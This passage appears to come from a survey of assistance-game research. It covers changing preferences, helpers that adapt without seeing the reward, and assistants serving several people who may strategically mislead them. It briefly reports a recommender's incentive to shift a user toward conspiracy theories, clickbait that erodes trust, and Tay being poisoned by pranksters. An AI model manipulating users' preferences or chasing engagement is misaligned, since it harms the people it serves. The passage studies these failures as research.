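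A standard assistance game hides the problem by assuming that $\theta$ is fixed. An assistant that made this assumption would take Bob's new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories as evidence that he had always liked them.

Carroll and colleagues also show that a person's rewards and the way they change aren't enough to determine what an AI should do. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the rewards and their changes can do both. Designers could add information about which changes each person would endorse. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends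 partly on leaving such information out, but doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice.

They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, it allows only doing nothing. Planning over a shorter period removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which pleases a reader today and destroys her trust later. These examples are small and use invented rewards, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

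### Helping without seeing the reward

The assistant in the repeated game had to observe its reward. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, developed a method for a helper that sees only the other player's actions and never estimates what she wants. The human chooses $x$, the helper chooses $u$, and both want to minimise a cost $f(x, u)$ that only she knows. In period $k$, the helper commits to a rule for reacting to her:

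$$\pi_k(x) = u_{k-1} + \nu_k L_k (x - x_{k-1}).$$

$L_k$ sets the direction of the reaction and $\nu_k$ sets its strength. The human adapts to the rule until she finds the best $x$ she can. The helper then starts again from the new pair of actions, using another direction.

Suppose a woman wears an exoskeleton. Her pace is $x$, the device pushes with strength $u$, and her effort is $(x-3)^2 + (u-1)^2$. Both $x$ and $u$ start at 0, so her effort starts at 10.

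| Helper's rule | Where she settles | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| $u = x$ | $x = 2,\ u = 2$ | 2 |
| $u = 4 - x$ | $x = 3,\ u = 1$ | 0 |

Each rule the helper chooses confines the pair to a line through their current position, and she finds the lowest point on that line.

The method has no explicit human model, but it still assumes that she responds to the combined effect of her pace and the device's reaction. If she treated the push as fixed, she would go straight to $x = 3$, the device would push at 3, and they would stay there with an effort of 4. The method also assumes that she wants whatever she settles on, so it would optimise for a bad habit too.

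The convergence proof needs three more assumptions. The cost must be smooth. It must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out false minima by requiring a steep slope wherever the cost is well above its lowest value. And the lines must line up well enough with directions that reduce the cost. Writing $z_k$ for the pair of actions after period $k$ and $f^*$ for the lowest cost, the result is

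$$\mathbb{E}[f(z_k)] - f^* \le \rho^k \big(f(z_0) - f^*\big) + \varepsilon_\infty,$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $\rho = 0.8$, ten periods remove about 89% of the excess cost. The last term is the error that remains when the human adapts noisily, and it is zero when she doesn't. A stronger reaction speeds up progress but also amplifies the noise, as Isa's poster on the method explains.

The poster reports an experiment with 80 people, ten for each starting point. In another test, the helper balanced a pole on a cart together with a reinforcement learning agent. Isa and colleagues report consistent convergence in both. The closely related *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) also reports convergence with people. Success was easy to check there because the researchers had given people a cost function to minimise. It is much harder to check when the cost is a person's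 own, although walking is a partial exception because researchers can measure the energy people use from their breathing.

A helper can also vary its behaviour to learn the reward. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant first commits to a policy, such as which doors in a maze to unlock, and then watches which path the human takes. Different layouts rule out different goals, and in simulations varying the layout gave better estimates of the reward than watching the human in one fixed maze. This assistant could apply what it had learned to a new maze, while Isa and colleagues' helper would have to search again if the cost function changed.

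### Several people with different aims

When an assistant serves several people, its goal can no longer match everyone's. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards while each person maximises her own, which gives people a reason to mislead the assistant.

Suppose Alice wants the flat at 19°C and her flatmate wants it at 23°C. Each sets the dial for a while, and the assistant then adopts the average. If both are honest, it chooses 21°C. But if Alice sets the dial to 15°C, the average is 19°C, which is what she wants. Standard maximum-entropy IRL can be manipulated in the same way when it pools several people's demonstrations, because it matches the average features of those demonstrations.

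A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that no averaging rule can fix this in general. If a rule gives every person a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then it allows only two outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks at random between rules of these kinds. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that manipulation is also computationally feasible, since an efficient algorithm can find a misleading demonstration. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples.

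Their remedy, which they call a collegial mechanism, is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. If Alice has to live at the temperature she demonstrates, exaggerating makes her cold. Let $\beta$ be the weight she gives to the demonstration period relative to what the assistant does afterwards (a different $\beta$ from the one in the Boltzmann model). If her discomfort grows with the square of the error and her flatmate is honest, she chooses the dial setting $d$ that minimises

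$$\beta (d - 19)^2 + \Big(\frac{d + 23}{2} - 19\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0$ she sets 15°C, and with $\beta = 1$ she sets 18.2°C. On a continuous dial she always exaggerates a little, because a tiny lie barely affects her own comfort. If the dial has only whole degrees, she is honest once $\beta$ exceeds 1.75. Fickinger and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards are at most $M$ and a person's best option beats every worse one by at least $\gamma$, honesty is always best when $\beta > M/\gamma$.

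Smaller weights can also help. Suppose three people vote on dinner, with ties broken at random. Alice values pizza at 0.5, noodles at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. One of the others votes for noodles and the other for soup. If Alice votes honestly for pizza, the result is a three-way tie, which gives her 0.33 on average. If she votes for noodles, she gets 0.4. But if she also has to eat a portion of whatever she votes for, voting for noodles gives her 0.1 less from that portion and only 0.07 more from the outcome, so she votes for pizza. In votes like this one, giving the demonstration (here, the portion she eats) the same weight as the outcome reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can benefit the voter from 1/3 to 1/9.

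The remedy is weakest when the assistant's behaviour matters most. In Fickinger and colleagues' gridworld test, people had to care about the demonstration roughly 100 times as much as about the assistant's behaviour before honesty was their best strategy. With a long-lived assistant, people have reason to care more about its behaviour than about the demonstration. If one week of dial settings determines the temperature for the following year, $\beta$ is about 1/52, and Alice sets 15.3°C.

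Honest choices also don't give the assistant all the information it needs. Suppose two people value three films at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle film has the highest total, but neither would choose it, so an assistant that sees only their favourites can't know it is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose rewarding people only for choices they haven't made before, which gives them a reason to choose options in order from best to worst. Their method guarantees a total within a factor on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ of the best possible, where $M$ is now the number of options. With 100 options, that factor is about 21 before constants. The method can fall short of the best total because a ranking shows what each person prefers but not how strongly.
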